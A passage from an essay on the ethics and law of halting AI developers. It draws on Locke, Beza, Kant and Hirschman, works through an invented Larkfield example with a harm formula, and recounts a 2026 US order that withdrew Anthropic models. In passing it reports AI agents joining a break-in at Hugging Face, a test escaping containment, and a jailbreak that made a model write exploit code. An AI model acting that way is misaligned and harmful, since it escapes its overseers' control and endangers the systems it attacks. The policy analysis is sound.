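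The same reasoning limits the state. An official who could halt any company at will, without giving reasons or allowing an appeal, would have uncontrolled power over its staff and customers. On the republican view, a power to halt companies must therefore come with a way to contest its use.

### Charters and licences as public grants

Companies exist as legal persons, and their owners usually avoid personal liability for company debts, only because legislation provides for it. Some argue that if the public grants these privileges for its own benefit, it may withdraw them from a company that uses them to endanger people.

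Incorporation is rarely a special favour today. Almost anyone who files the right forms can incorporate, and investors rely on it. Withdrawing incorporation would also be a poor way to stop dangerous work, because the same people could continue as a partnership or incorporate in another country. Dissolving the company would end the legal person that owes the safety duties and could leave its creditors with a claim on the machines that hold the model weights.

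A licence is more precise because it permits a particular activity on stated conditions, and a regulator can suspend that activity without dissolving the company. The US Food and Drug Administration authorises medical devices that use AI before companies may sell them, and it can order recalls or withdraw authorisation. Rost rates the agency's accountability as strong. California likewise suspended Pony.ai's testing permit. But a regulator can revoke a licence only if the legislature has already required one.

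The basic right to stop a danger doesn't depend on having granted the developer a charter or licence. For example, the state could stop a hobbyist with no charter from running a dangerous model in his garage. A licence adds fair warning of who may stop the developer and for what.

### Property, due process and democratic authorisation

The owners can appeal to Locke too, since he says a legislature breaks its trust when it invades its subjects' property. Investors paid for the models and engineers built them under laws that allowed the work. A long halt can cost the owners almost as much as a seizure, because few customers may buy a model that has fallen months behind its rivals, and idle engineers will leave. Customers who built businesses on the model also lose money, though they did nothing wrong. If officials may impose these losses based on a forecast of harm, investors may hesitate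 to fund even careful developers.

Property has never included a right to endanger other people, so owners' property rights cannot rule out every halt, but they do limit what the state may do. Officials may stop a dangerous use without acquiring the assets, and they should compensate a developer they halt by mistake. Suárez treated goods differently from lives because lost goods can be repaid, which favours caution about lives when the evidence is uncertain. But a lost lead over rivals is hard to price, so compensation won't always cover the owners' loss.

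A developer can also object that a halt before a hearing punishes it on suspicion. The official who orders the halt may have written the standard and judged the evidence, and may not want to admit an error. Even *The Right of Magistrates Over Their Subjects*, Theodore Beza's sixteenth-century Protestant defence of armed resistance to tyrants, says a king could dismiss a lower official only after a regular hearing. Hobbes, who wanted sovereigns to have nearly unlimited power, still argued that subjects could sue them under existing law over property or penalties.

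The distinction between defence and punishment answers part of this objection. A brief halt to contain a danger is defensive, so it may come before the hearing if the hearing follows quickly. Fines, dissolution and permanent removal of the directors are punishment or close to it, and should wait for a finding. Officials could abuse this distinction by renewing a temporary order month after month, so each order needs an end date, and officials should have to prove their case again to extend it.

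The democratic objection is that elected legislators should decide. In California and New York they chose published safety frameworks and modest fines, and a regulator, judge or campaign group that imposed a halt without legal authority would be replacing that choice with its own. Safety researchers who think the legislators got it wrong were not elected, and the public includes people who use these models every day as well as people who fear them.

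This argument is decisive against anyone who claims a power that the legislature withheld. But the legislature could still create that power, and a disclosure statute doesn't repeal the general law on negligence. One electorate's choice also settles less than it seems to, because a stolen model could hurt people in countries with no vote in California or New York, and so could a halt that cut them off from a service they depend on.

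### Who may act

Defenders of resistance disagreed about who could take part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suárez held that only "lesser magistrates", officials below the king, may try to overthrow a government. In his discussion of the English oath of allegiance, Suárez says that a superior or the whole community may punish a ruler, but private persons may not. A Spanish article, *Juicio, deposición y occisión del tirano en Francisco Suárez* (2019), reports that he let the political community, or the Pope if the ruler was Christian, depose a tyrant by legal judgment. He also let any citizen defend the state against a king who was actually trying to destroy it, reasoning that the citizen then acted for the community.

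Beza sets out the doctrine of lesser magistrates more fully. Private citizens may refuse to carry out a tyrant's wrongful orders, but they may not fight a ruler whom the people lawfully accepted. Lesser magistrates, meaning lower officials, may resist him by force because they hold office from the kingdom and have sworn to protect the people in their care. Private citizens may also fight a usurper, but they must first go to the magistrates and may act alone only if the magistrates connive at the usurpation or refuse to act.

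Locke argued that the people judge whether a government has broken its trust. He didn't expect this to cause constant unrest, because people put up with great mistakes and rise up only after a long series of abuses that all point the same way. When a government forfeits its power, that power returns to the community as a whole, not to any individual.

A developer is neither a lawful king nor a usurper. Beza restrained private citizens because one person cannot dissolve a bond that the whole people entered. The public has no such bond with a developer. His advice to go to the magistrates first still makes sense wherever magistrates exist. In the United States, the closest equivalent to a lower magistrate is probably a state attorney general or regulator, whose authority comes from law and who may be able to act when the national government doesn't. Beza also allowed people to refuse wrongful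 orders, which would cover an engineer who declines to start a training run she believes is unsafe.

There are good reasons to leave force to public authorities even when private people could use it effectively. People will disagree about whether a model is dangerous. If everyone is allowed to act on their own estimate, one group might cut the power to a data centre while another defends it, and neither has to hear the developer's side. Good intentions don't solve this, because commitment to other people's good doesn't give anyone authority over them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes of revolutionary leaders. A public body can demand records, hear both sides and make one decision that binds everyone, and a court can correct its mistakes.

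A law can also decide, before a crisis, who has the authority to act. The encyclopedia compares this to a patient who names someone to make medical decisions if she loses the ability to make them. Its example is a Turkish law that authorised the army to depose a government that violated the constitution's secularism. An AI statute could name the official who may halt a developer, what that official must first establish, and who takes over if the official has a conflict of interest. The Turkish example also shows why the choice of agent matters, since generals may have ambitions of their own.

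### When the state will not act

A state may decline to act because its officials examined the evidence and judged the developer safe enough. People who disagree can go to court, to another level of government or to the voters. Locke allows force only where someone has blocked the appeal to law, which is not the case when people have appealed and lost. If officials refuse to look at the evidence, other public bodies have a stronger reason to step in.

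Regulatory capture is worse because officials then serve the company they are supposed to control, so their finding that it is safe is weak evidence. In Locke's view, a ruler breaks his trust when he uses public money and offices to corrupt the people's representatives. But if a developer has captured one agency, an independent court or a state government may still be able to act, and either has a better claim to do so than a private group.

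The state may also have its own stake in the developer, as a customer, an investor or a military user. It might protect a failing company whose models it needs, or accuse a careful one to gain control of its models. An independent court should therefore decide whether the developer has failed, rather than the officials who stand to gain.

If no public body can act in time, the right of defence remains. It plainly covers a company that shuts intruding agents out of its own systems, as Hugging Face did. It probably also covers an engineer who defies instructions by stopping a test that is escaping containment. Outsiders have a much weaker claim to force their way into a developer, because they seldom know enough about what is happening inside to judge whether the danger is immediate or whether their action would end it.

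### Six conditions for a defensible action

Just-war theory, the branch of ethics that asks when war is justified, supplies most of the tests for enforcement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies just cause, proportionality, likelihood of success, rightful authority and necessity to revolutions. Adapted to a developer, and with a separate test for evidence, they become six conditions:

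- Serious breach: the developer has failed in a duty that protects people from grave harm.
- Adequate evidence: the evidence is strong enough for the action proposed, so a permanent removal needs more than a three-day pause.
- Rightful authority: the person or body acting has a legal power to do so, or faces an emergency in which no public body can act in time.
- Necessity: no less harmful measure would deal with the danger.
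- Proportion: the harm the action prevents outweighs the harm it does, including harm to customers and staff who did nothing wrong.
- Reasonable prospect of success: the action is likely enough to reduce the danger, which requires a comparison with what would happen otherwise.

A halt or a replacement must meet all six. A customer who merely cancels a subscription need not.

Locke expected people to wait for "manifest evidence" and for the harm to become general, which would often be too late if a model has been stolen or has escaped. His argument for prevention supports acting earlier. The developer also holds most of the records, so a rule requiring full proof would reward it for hiding them. If a developer refuses a lawful request for its logs, a regulator may reasonably treat the refusal as grounds for suspicion, though not as proof of a breach.

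Suppose a developer called Larkfield must ensure that no employee acting alone can copy the weights of its most capable model. An auditor finds that one engineer can. Nobody has stolen anything, and Larkfield promises to fix the fault within thirty days. The breach is serious because a theft would be irreversible, and the auditor's evidence is good. But a halt fails the necessity condition, because an order to fix the fault, followed by an inspection, would probably be enough.

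In September the auditor finds the same fault on a new cluster of machines, and three weeks of access logs are missing. Locke describes passengers who conclude that their captain is taking them to Algiers because he returns to that course whenever the wind allows. Two lapses don't show such a plan. But a regulator doesn't need to prove one, because storing the weights carelessly exposes them just as much as doing it on purpose. The second lapse matters mainly because it makes another promise from Larkfield harder to believe.

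If a statute gives it the power, the regulator may now order Larkfield to stop work on the new cluster, move the weights to secure machines and admit an outside security team. That order deals with the known danger and leaves the company's own security staff at work. Neither the order nor closing the whole company would do anything about a copy of the weights that someone had already taken. Larkfield's older models run on separate machines and hospitals use them, so shutting them down would be neither necessary nor proportionate.

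Larkfield's owners could still contest the finding at a prompt hearing and claim compensation if the auditor was wrong. If Larkfield restarted the cluster in secret, the regulator would have a case for a wider halt, and perhaps for asking a court to put someone else in charge of the weights. If Larkfield had only filed two reports late, the first condition would not be met, and a fine would be enough. If no statute gave the regulator power to stop the cluster, even September's evidence would not create that power, and the regulator would have to ask a court or the legislature to act.

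## The objection that stopping the developer defeats its own aim

The objection to halting an AI developer is that enforcing its safety duty can leave people in more danger than before. Opponents of revolution have long made a similar claim about overthrowing governments. Kant argued from what it takes for anyone to have secure rights at all, while others predicted that anarchy would follow. The objection to halting a developer is also a prediction, so its strength depends on the facts of each case.

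### Kant's argument and the fear of anarchy

Immanuel Kant held that people may never use force against their government, even a tyrannical one. Maliks (2023), in *Kant and the French Revolution*, reconstructs his reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People may limit one another's freedom only by rules that leave everyone equally free.
2. That principle doesn't settle who owns what or what a contract requires, so someone has to decide.
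3. If a private person decides for everyone, the others live under that person's will and are no longer equally free.
4. Only a public authority that makes law in everyone's name can decide without wronging anyone.
5. A person who resists by force whenever he finds a law unjust makes that authority depend on his own judgement.
6. If everyone adopted that rule, there could be no public authority, and nobody's rights would be secure.

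Kant would have condemned even a rebellion that ended well, since, as Maliks stresses, he was not predicting what rebellion would do to society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* adds his argument about sovereignty, which is that a people with a right to rebel would be both subject to the state and above it, and no higher judge could settle a dispute between the two.

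None of this protects a company, since a regulator that halts one leaves the legal order intact. Kant's theory supports the regulator, because he justified state coercion as "hindering a hindrance to freedom", meaning that the state may use force against someone who wrongfully restricts other people's freedom.

The developer also matters to safety differently from how Kant thought the state matters to rights. He thought only a state could settle what people owe one another. If the developer is gone, everyone still knows that the weights need guarding, and the state can still order someone to guard them. All that may be missing is someone able to do the work.

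Kant's argument does apply to private force, such as a break-in at a data centre to destroy a model. He is stricter than Locke, because he would consider the break-in wrong even if the intruders were right about the danger. Maliks cites the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who calls well-meant resistance a kind of paternalism. But Kant defended public criticism of the government, allowed a parliament to refuse it money, and excused individuals from obeying orders that conflict with "inner morality". His argument doesn't condemn customers who cancel or engineers who resign, because they use no force.

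The fear of anarchy, by contrast, rests on probabilities. Hobbes thought the fall of a government would be catastrophic, but Locke was less worried because he expected people's peaceful habits to survive it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on revolution argues instead that the danger depends largely on whether the people who act have institutions to organise them. The American colonists had their own legislatures, whereas in the early stages of the Russian Revolution, mutinying soldiers and striking workers acted separately and factions fought one another. Organisation can also develop partway through, as in the Iranian Revolution, which began with scattered student protests that Ayatollah Khomeini turned into an organised movement through an existing religious network.

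Halting a developer is much riskier if nobody has prepared for it. A regulator that already has a list of every copy of the weights and a security team on call faces far less danger than one that starts looking for both on the day of the halt order.

### Perversity, futility and jeopardy

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), sorted two centuries of arguments against reform into three kinds: that the reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve (perversity), that it will change nothing (futility), and that it will endanger something valuable that people already have (jeopardy). Hirschman was suspicious of how readily people use these arguments, but he didn't think they were always false.

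He also noticed that futility and perversity are hard to reconcile, since an action that changes nothing cannot make things worse. People who oppose halting an AI developer sometimes claim both, saying that a halt is pointless because rivals would do the same work and dangerous because rivals would do it less carefully. They need evidence that rivals would replace the danger a halt removes to show that it is futile, and evidence that rivals would more than replace it, or that the halt would do harm in some other way, to show that it is perverse.

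### Continuing duties that nobody performs

This is a jeopardy argument. The developer's security staff, monitoring and repairs now give the public some protection, which a halt might end. The main premise comes from Ball's list of tasks for which only the developer could take primary responsibility, although he did not use the list to oppose halts.

Customers can also lose a service on which other people's safety depends. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out how developers should respond when a released model proves dangerous. In a hypothetical case it describes, agents built on a company's model run a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company limits how many requests each customer can send, but exempts emergency services and energy firms it has approved in advance. The paper also recommends falling back on an earlier model and requiring customers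 in critical fields to keep a backup. A regulator could write the same exemptions into an order.

The proper comparison is between the care a developer would give its systems after being halted and the care it gives them now. Comparing a halted developer with a perfect one overstates the objection. Larkfield, the invented company that twice let a single engineer copy its weights, was already protecting them badly before any regulator intervened.

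The developer may also have caused part of the danger itself. Suppose Larkfield keeps no list of where its weights are and lets nobody outside the company learn its alert system. Halting Larkfield is then more dangerous, and if that danger protects it from a halt, every developer has a reason to make itself hard to replace. The objection could still be right about the immediate decision, since a regulator shouldn't leave weights unguarded to punish Larkfield. But Larkfield deserves little sympathy when it cites a danger it could have removed by keeping a list, and the regulator should require handover plans from every developer in advance.

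### Work that moves to less careful rivals

Displacement occurs when a halted developer's customers, staff and work move to its rivals. O'Brien and colleagues warn that customers may switch during a long interruption, leaving a cautious company to bear the cost of withdrawing its model while less cautious ones profit.

One version of the objection is that stopping a developer could increase the risk it was meant to reduce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says the company would welcome more time to prepare for powerful AI, but warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let "the least cautious actors" catch up. It adds that if one company paused alone, another would merely take the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes the related claim that a careful company can make the overall risk lower than it would be if the company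 didn't exist. He argues that other companies copy its safety methods, partly because they compete with it for staff.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter from employees of several developers, makes the weaker claim that competitive pressure discourages every company and country from slowing down alone (reproduced in part in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all would do better if they all cooperated.

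Critics of the letter raised opposing objections, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied that the companies "could just stop".

Sinofsky's retort is too quick, because a company that stops alone may lose its customers to someone worse. But that argument doesn't carry over to a government order, because a state, unlike a company, can forbid every developer in its territory to take up the halted work. OpenAI can hardly object in principle, since it wrote in a June report that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace of AI (quoted in Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*).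 The hard problem for a state acting at home is therefore the work that would move abroad.

Amodei also concedes that a company at the front speeds up the whole field. This weakens his case, because halting that company might slow its rivals a little, as well as sending them its customers.

### Stopping every developer at once

Some people accept that halting one company is futile and conclude that all of them must stop. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”* takes this position. It appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that AI far beyond human ability would kill everyone. If Sam Altman tried to close OpenAI, the article argues, the company and Microsoft would resist and might replace him, and if OpenAI closed anyway, another company or country would build the same thing. The article concludes that governments should impose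 a worldwide halt and give the companies no veto.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also favour a worldwide halt but see some use in starting with one country. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. They expect that a halt in the United States alone would not last, because other countries would eventually catch up. Until then, the country's lead would give it time to negotiate, and what it gave up by stopping would show other governments that it was serious. If the lead is small or has gone, they think China has to be part of the halt from the start.

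Anthropic expects that it would pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It is less optimistic about verification, arguing that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and that a developer who continued in secret could take the lead. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) reports that rival companies would probably do the checking. Barnett and Scher point out that large numbers of AI chips are detectable and that few companies can make them. This is compatible with Anthropic's concern, since an inspector may find a data centre without knowing what its chips are computing. Better algorithms could also make dangerous training possible in smaller data centres, which are harder to find.

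Amodei rejects a general stop as infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he thinks that developers can build it safely and that its benefits are great. He wants companies to slow down together instead, but even that proposal has met resistance. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a commentary on the proposal, that President Trump refused a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

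Kant's worry about missing authority also applies here, because no common government can order every country to stop. He expected states to refuse a world government with power over them, so he settled for a league that members could leave at will. Countries could probably leave a treaty halting AI in the same way.

### Failures that developers hide

If reporting a serious failure can lead to a halt, developers may stop reporting. The threat of a halt could therefore leave regulators knowing less about the dangers they are supposed to control, even if no halt ever took place. The METR and Redwood investigators of the July incident similarly feared that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in.

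Suppose that reporting a fault costs Larkfield a two-week halt worth $100 million. If it hides the fault and an inspector finds out, a longer halt and a fine cost it $400 million. If the chance of discovery is *q*, hiding costs $400 million × *q* on average, so reporting is cheaper only if *q* is above 25%. If being caught also cost only $100 million, hiding would be cheaper on average unless discovery was certain.

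Regulators can therefore encourage honesty by giving companies that report their own faults a shorter halt, lasting only as long as the repair. If reporting cost Larkfield $20 million, a 5% chance of discovery would be enough to encourage it to report. Regulators can also raise that chance. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants embedded evaluators to report incidents and check that companies keep their safety commitments. That would help only if the evaluators could see the relevant records and publish what they found.

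Even without the threat of a halt, developers have reasons to hide failures. O'Brien and colleagues note that competition tempts companies to play down a model's risks so they can release it sooner. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which hid limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. So only the extra concealment that a halting power causes counts against it.

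The record from 2026 gives little evidence of how large that extra would be. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in that month's break-in, but Hugging Face had already published its own account. Anthropic searched its transcripts and reported what it found, but none of the state AI statutes, as Perez reads them, would have let anyone interrupt Anthropic's systems as a result.

### Threats that are too costly to carry out

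The threat of a halt will not deter a developer that expects the state to back down, although a halt might still be useful if the state carried it out.

Axios reports some of the facts behind this worry, though it presents them as obstacles to a slowdown, not as an argument about deterrence. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, and a record third of American wealth is in those same shares. The president has also publicly rejected a slowdown, which adds to the doubt. Developers' own promises are open to doubt too. In Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus argues that Anthropic wants people to discuss a pause it has no plan to take.

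The stock market figures concern a whole industry, though. Stopping work on one of Larkfield's clusters for three weeks would not endanger a third of American wealth, so Larkfield might well believe that a regulator would do it. Smaller halts are more credible because the state can bear the consequences. Having a caretaker ready also makes a halt more credible, because it would limit the damage.

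A threat can also deter even if it might not be carried out. If a breach carries a 2% chance of a halt that would cost Larkfield $5 billion, the expected cost is $100 million, compared with New York's maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. A legislature could make the threat more credible by requiring a halt after specified breaches unless an official publishes reasons against it, though a later legislature could repeal the rule.

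### A test for a single halt

A regulator deciding whether to halt one developer needs to estimate five quantities over the same period:

- *H* is the expected harm from the developer's new activity, such as training and releasing new models.
- *d* is the share of that activity that would move to rivals.
- *r* is the harm rivals do per unit of activity, divided by the harm this developer does per unit. A value of 2 means that the rivals are twice as dangerous.
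- *L* is the expected harm from the developer's existing systems as it tends them now.
- *M* is the expected harm from those systems if the regulator halts the developer.

Without a halt, the total expected harm is *H* + *L*. With one, rivals take over a share *d* of the new activity and do *r* times as much harm with it, so the total is *Hdr* + *M*. The halt lowers harm when

*Hdr* + *M* < *H* + *L*

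which rearranges to

*H*(1 − *dr*) > *M* − *L*

The left side is the harm from new activity that the halt prevents, minus the harm that rivals add. The right side is the extra harm from systems that lose their usual care. In Hirschman's terms, if *dr* equals 1, the halt is futile as a way of reducing harm from new activity, because rivals replace all the danger. If *dr* is greater than 1, displacement alone makes the halt perverse. The jeopardy is a large gap between *M* and *L*.

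Suppose that for Larkfield *H* = 10, *d* = 0.6, *L* = 2 and *M* = 5, in any common unit of harm. The total without a halt is 12. The table gives four possibilities, all with invented numbers.

| Situation | *H*(1 − *dr*) | *M* − *L* | Total harm with the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals are safer (*r* = 0.8) | 5.2 | 3 | 9.8 |
| Rivals are more dangerous (*r* = 1.5) | 1 | 3 | 14 |
| Rivals are more dangerous, but a caretaker cuts *M* to 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 11.5 |
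| All developers stop (*d* = 0) | 10 | 3 | 5 |

The halt helps if the rivals are safer and backfires if they are more dangerous. Even with more dangerous rivals, it helps if there is a good caretaker or if every developer stops. The last row overstates the benefit of a general halt, however, because it counts only Larkfield's existing systems, and every other developer that stopped would also have systems to look after. It also sets *d* to zero, but *d* would be higher if anyone carried on in secret.

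A regulator doesn't need an exact value for *r*. It needs to know whether *r* is above or below the point where the two sides are equal:

*r* = (1 − (*M* − *L*)/*H*) / *d*

For Larkfield the limit is about 1.17, so the halt helps as long as rivals are no more than about 17% more dangerous per unit of activity. With the caretaker, the limit rises to about 1.58.

### How large displacement really is

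Nobody appears to have measured *d* or *r* for a frontier developer. The available evidence is indirect, and much of it comes from people with a stake in the answer.

Alberto argues that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If so, halting one would mostly help the other, and if both were halted, other developers could at first take over little of their frontier work. But Axios reports that open-weight models in China are closing the gap, which suggests that others could catch up.

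The number of customers who switch may also be a poor guide to *d*. A rival that takes on Larkfield's customers needs chips to serve them, which may leave it fewer for training. Later it can spend the revenue from them on more chips and more training. A halt of a few days is therefore likely to shift little of the dangerous work to rivals, while a halt of a year is likely to shift more. Rivals that were rushing mainly to keep up with Larkfield might even slow down for a while.

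The evidence on *r* suggests that the leading American developers are not very far apart. Amodei says that incidents similar to but less severe than the one at Hugging Face have happened across the industry, including at his own company. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that no developer has solved alignment (making a model's goals match what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Neither statement gives a rate of harm, and a company that searches hard for incidents will report more of them. If *r* is about 1, the halt in the Larkfield example helps unless more than 70% of the work moves.

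A rival that publishes its weights could be much more dangerous for the same amount of activity, because it can't withdraw a model afterwards. Its models may also be less capable, which would reduce the danger. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *When AI builds itself* asked Anthropic which less cautious actors it had in mind. Any developer that argues such actors would take its place ought to answer that question, with names and evidence.

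The argument also can't work for every developer. If Larkfield's only rival is 1.5 times as dangerous as Larkfield, then Larkfield is 1/1.5, or about 0.67, times as dangerous as the rival, so only Larkfield can claim to be the safer one. The developer that is most dangerous per unit has an *r* of at most 1. Since *d* can't normally exceed 1 either, displacement alone can't make halting that developer backfire, unless the extra work makes its rivals more careless. A developer that regulators want to halt for a serious breach is more likely than average to be the most dangerous one, though it may only be the one that was honest about its failures.

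### What the test leaves out

The test covers one halt and leaves out how other developers respond to it. With *r* = 1.5 and no caretaker, halting Larkfield raises total harm by 2. Suppose five other developers, each with an *H* of 10, respond by becoming careful enough to cut their own expected harm by 5%. That prevents 2.5 in harm, so the halt lowers the total by 0.5. If they respond by hiding their failures instead, the halt raises total harm by more than 2.

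It also adds up harm without regard to who causes it or who suffers it. If Larkfield endangers people by leaving its weights unguarded, it wrongs them whether or not a rival would have done the same, just as a burglar can't keep stolen goods because another burglar would have taken them. A lower total wouldn't justify every halt either, since a halt that moved the danger to people in another country would need further defence. The total also leaves out customers' lost income and the benefits of delayed research, which belong under proportion, one of the six conditions for a defensible action.

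Uncertainty about *r* can leave a halt with almost no expected benefit. Suppose *r* is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.5. The halt lowers harm by 2.2 in the first case and raises it by 2 in the second, so on average it lowers harm by only 0.1. A regulator in that position would do better to find out more about the rivals, or to prepare a caretaker, than to rely on the average. If Larkfield's work would go mostly to the most careless rivals, the average would also overstate the benefit of a halt.

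Very different dangers can also have the same expected harm. An *H* of 10 could mean ten units of damage that insurance will pay to repair, or a 1% chance of permanently losing 1,000 units. People can lift a mistaken halt the next month, which is a reason to halt early when the new activity might do permanent harm. But a halt can also do permanent harm if someone steals model weights that it left unguarded.

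## Government orders to withdraw a model or stop its development

On June 12, 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models three days after their release. The order halted only part of the company's work, but it is the best available test of whether stopping a developer leaves people less safe.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The company therefore gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations, which use it to defend computer systems under Project Glasswing. It released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards.

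Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

Anthropic received a letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Mythos and Fable 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States. A US official later confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). It cited national security but gave no specific concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had 90 minutes to comply, Mondaq (2026) reports.

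The order concerned foreigners, but Americans lost access to both models too. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply immediately only by disabling the models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government knew its order would make the model unavailable and intended that result. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. If that was the real reason, the order makes more sense than as a response to one jailbreak, because a short delay could let defenders fix their systems before attackers got a powerful new tool. But the government never published this reason, so nobody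 could test it against the evidence.

Anthropic obeyed the order and did not sue, but it objected strongly. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws. It also said that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that nobody had shown that the jailbreak had caused harm. Anthropic argued that because no developer can prevent every jailbreak, applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially stop all new frontier releases.

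Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its own Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. The company had a large commercial interest in these results, but anyone with the Amazon report and access to the other models could repeat the tests. Anthropic also says researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre agreed that the company's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

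Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after 19 days offline. Mythos 5 remained limited to selected US organisations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

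### Who lost protection, and who made the repair

In the test for a single halt, *M* − *L* is the extra harm from existing systems when they lose their usual care. It was probably small in June, because Anthropic kept its offices, security staff and control of the weights, and a model that nobody can use doesn't need to be monitored for misuse.

However, the order left two groups less able to protect others. The Glasswing organisations lost Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given them to defend computer systems. Some US organisations got it back after two weeks, but others were still waiting on June 30, when the government lifted the controls. Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access to both models. If some of them worked on safeguards, the order made the repair harder. Anthropic has not said how many employees the order affected. An exemption for named safety staff and vetted defenders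 would have avoided most of this loss. The government may have worried about espionage, which would be a reason to vet these people individually.

Other customers lost a service but no protection. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, has sued the government over the harm to its business, according to Mondaq. That harm is a reason to think the order was disproportionate, even if it made nobody less safe.

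It is harder to judge how much danger the order removed, because that depends on what the jailbreak could unlock. If Anthropic is right about the Amazon technique, anyone who wanted those results could have got them from another model, so *dr* was close to 1 for this kind of misuse and the order was futile. But if the jailbreak could have unlocked Mythos 5's full abilities, no rival could have supplied them. Then *d* was close to zero for the most dangerous uses, and the order prevented nearly all of that harm while it lasted.

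Anthropic's tests support the first possibility, though they don't rule out a better jailbreak. The company expects that someone will eventually find one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Fable 5 still carried that risk when it returned in July, because the new classifier blocked only the reported technique. The order therefore gave the government some time and led to one narrow fix. The value of that time depends on how the government used it, and officials have published little about that.

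Anthropic fixed the flaw itself while under the order, though it still argued that the flaw hardly mattered. This undermines the claim that enforcement removes the only party able to perform the safety duties. The order withdrew Fable 5 but left Anthropic's staff free to work, and it gave the company a strong reason to act quickly, since it could not sell the model in the meantime.

A less cooperative developer might have refused to make the repair, but the public would still have been safe from misuse of Fable 5 while it stayed offline. Most of the harm from refusing would therefore have fallen on the developer. If a developer refused a continuing duty, such as guarding a model's weights, the public could be at risk even with the model offline.

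The order may not have been necessary. The government could have told Anthropic to fix the flaw within two weeks while Fable 5 stayed on sale, and the company would probably have trained the same classifier. Anthropic also had not clearly breached any duty. It had warned at launch that its safeguards were imperfect, and officials never identified a standard it had failed to meet. The June case is therefore useful evidence that a short halt need not backfire, but a much weaker example of how to justify one.

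### Existing powers in Europe and the United States

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an official evaluation has identified, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may fine a provider that doesn't comply with such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act's timetable allowed these fines from August 2, 2026.

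Before making a request, the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the provider, and can make any commitments offered there binding. This gives a careful company a chance to repair a model before customers lose it. The main limit is geographical, because a recall would remove a model from the European market but wouldn't stop an American company from training the next model or running tests like the one that led to the July break-in.

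US export controls work faster but are poorly suited to safety problems. The Commerce Department can tell a company, through an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence to export a particular product. In June, according to Mondaq, the government used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models for the first time. Perez notes that the government has not published the June directive or stated its legal basis. Because export controls govern who may receive a technology, they are of little use against an American company whose American staff are training a dangerous model for their own use.

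President Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued on June 2, set up a voluntary scheme in which the government may examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. It expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or advance approval of new models. Officials could still use other laws, and they did so with Anthropic ten days after the order.

OpenAI then delayed GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request. Perez says the request rested on voluntary agreements, but a company is less free to refuse when officials have just taken a competitor's model off the market. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the administration's scheme a de facto licensing system. By mid-October the government had not published its framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

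### Bills in Congress and a vetoed bill in California

None of the federal bills that would create a power to stop AI systems had become law by the start of December 2026. The main bills differ considerably in what they would allow.

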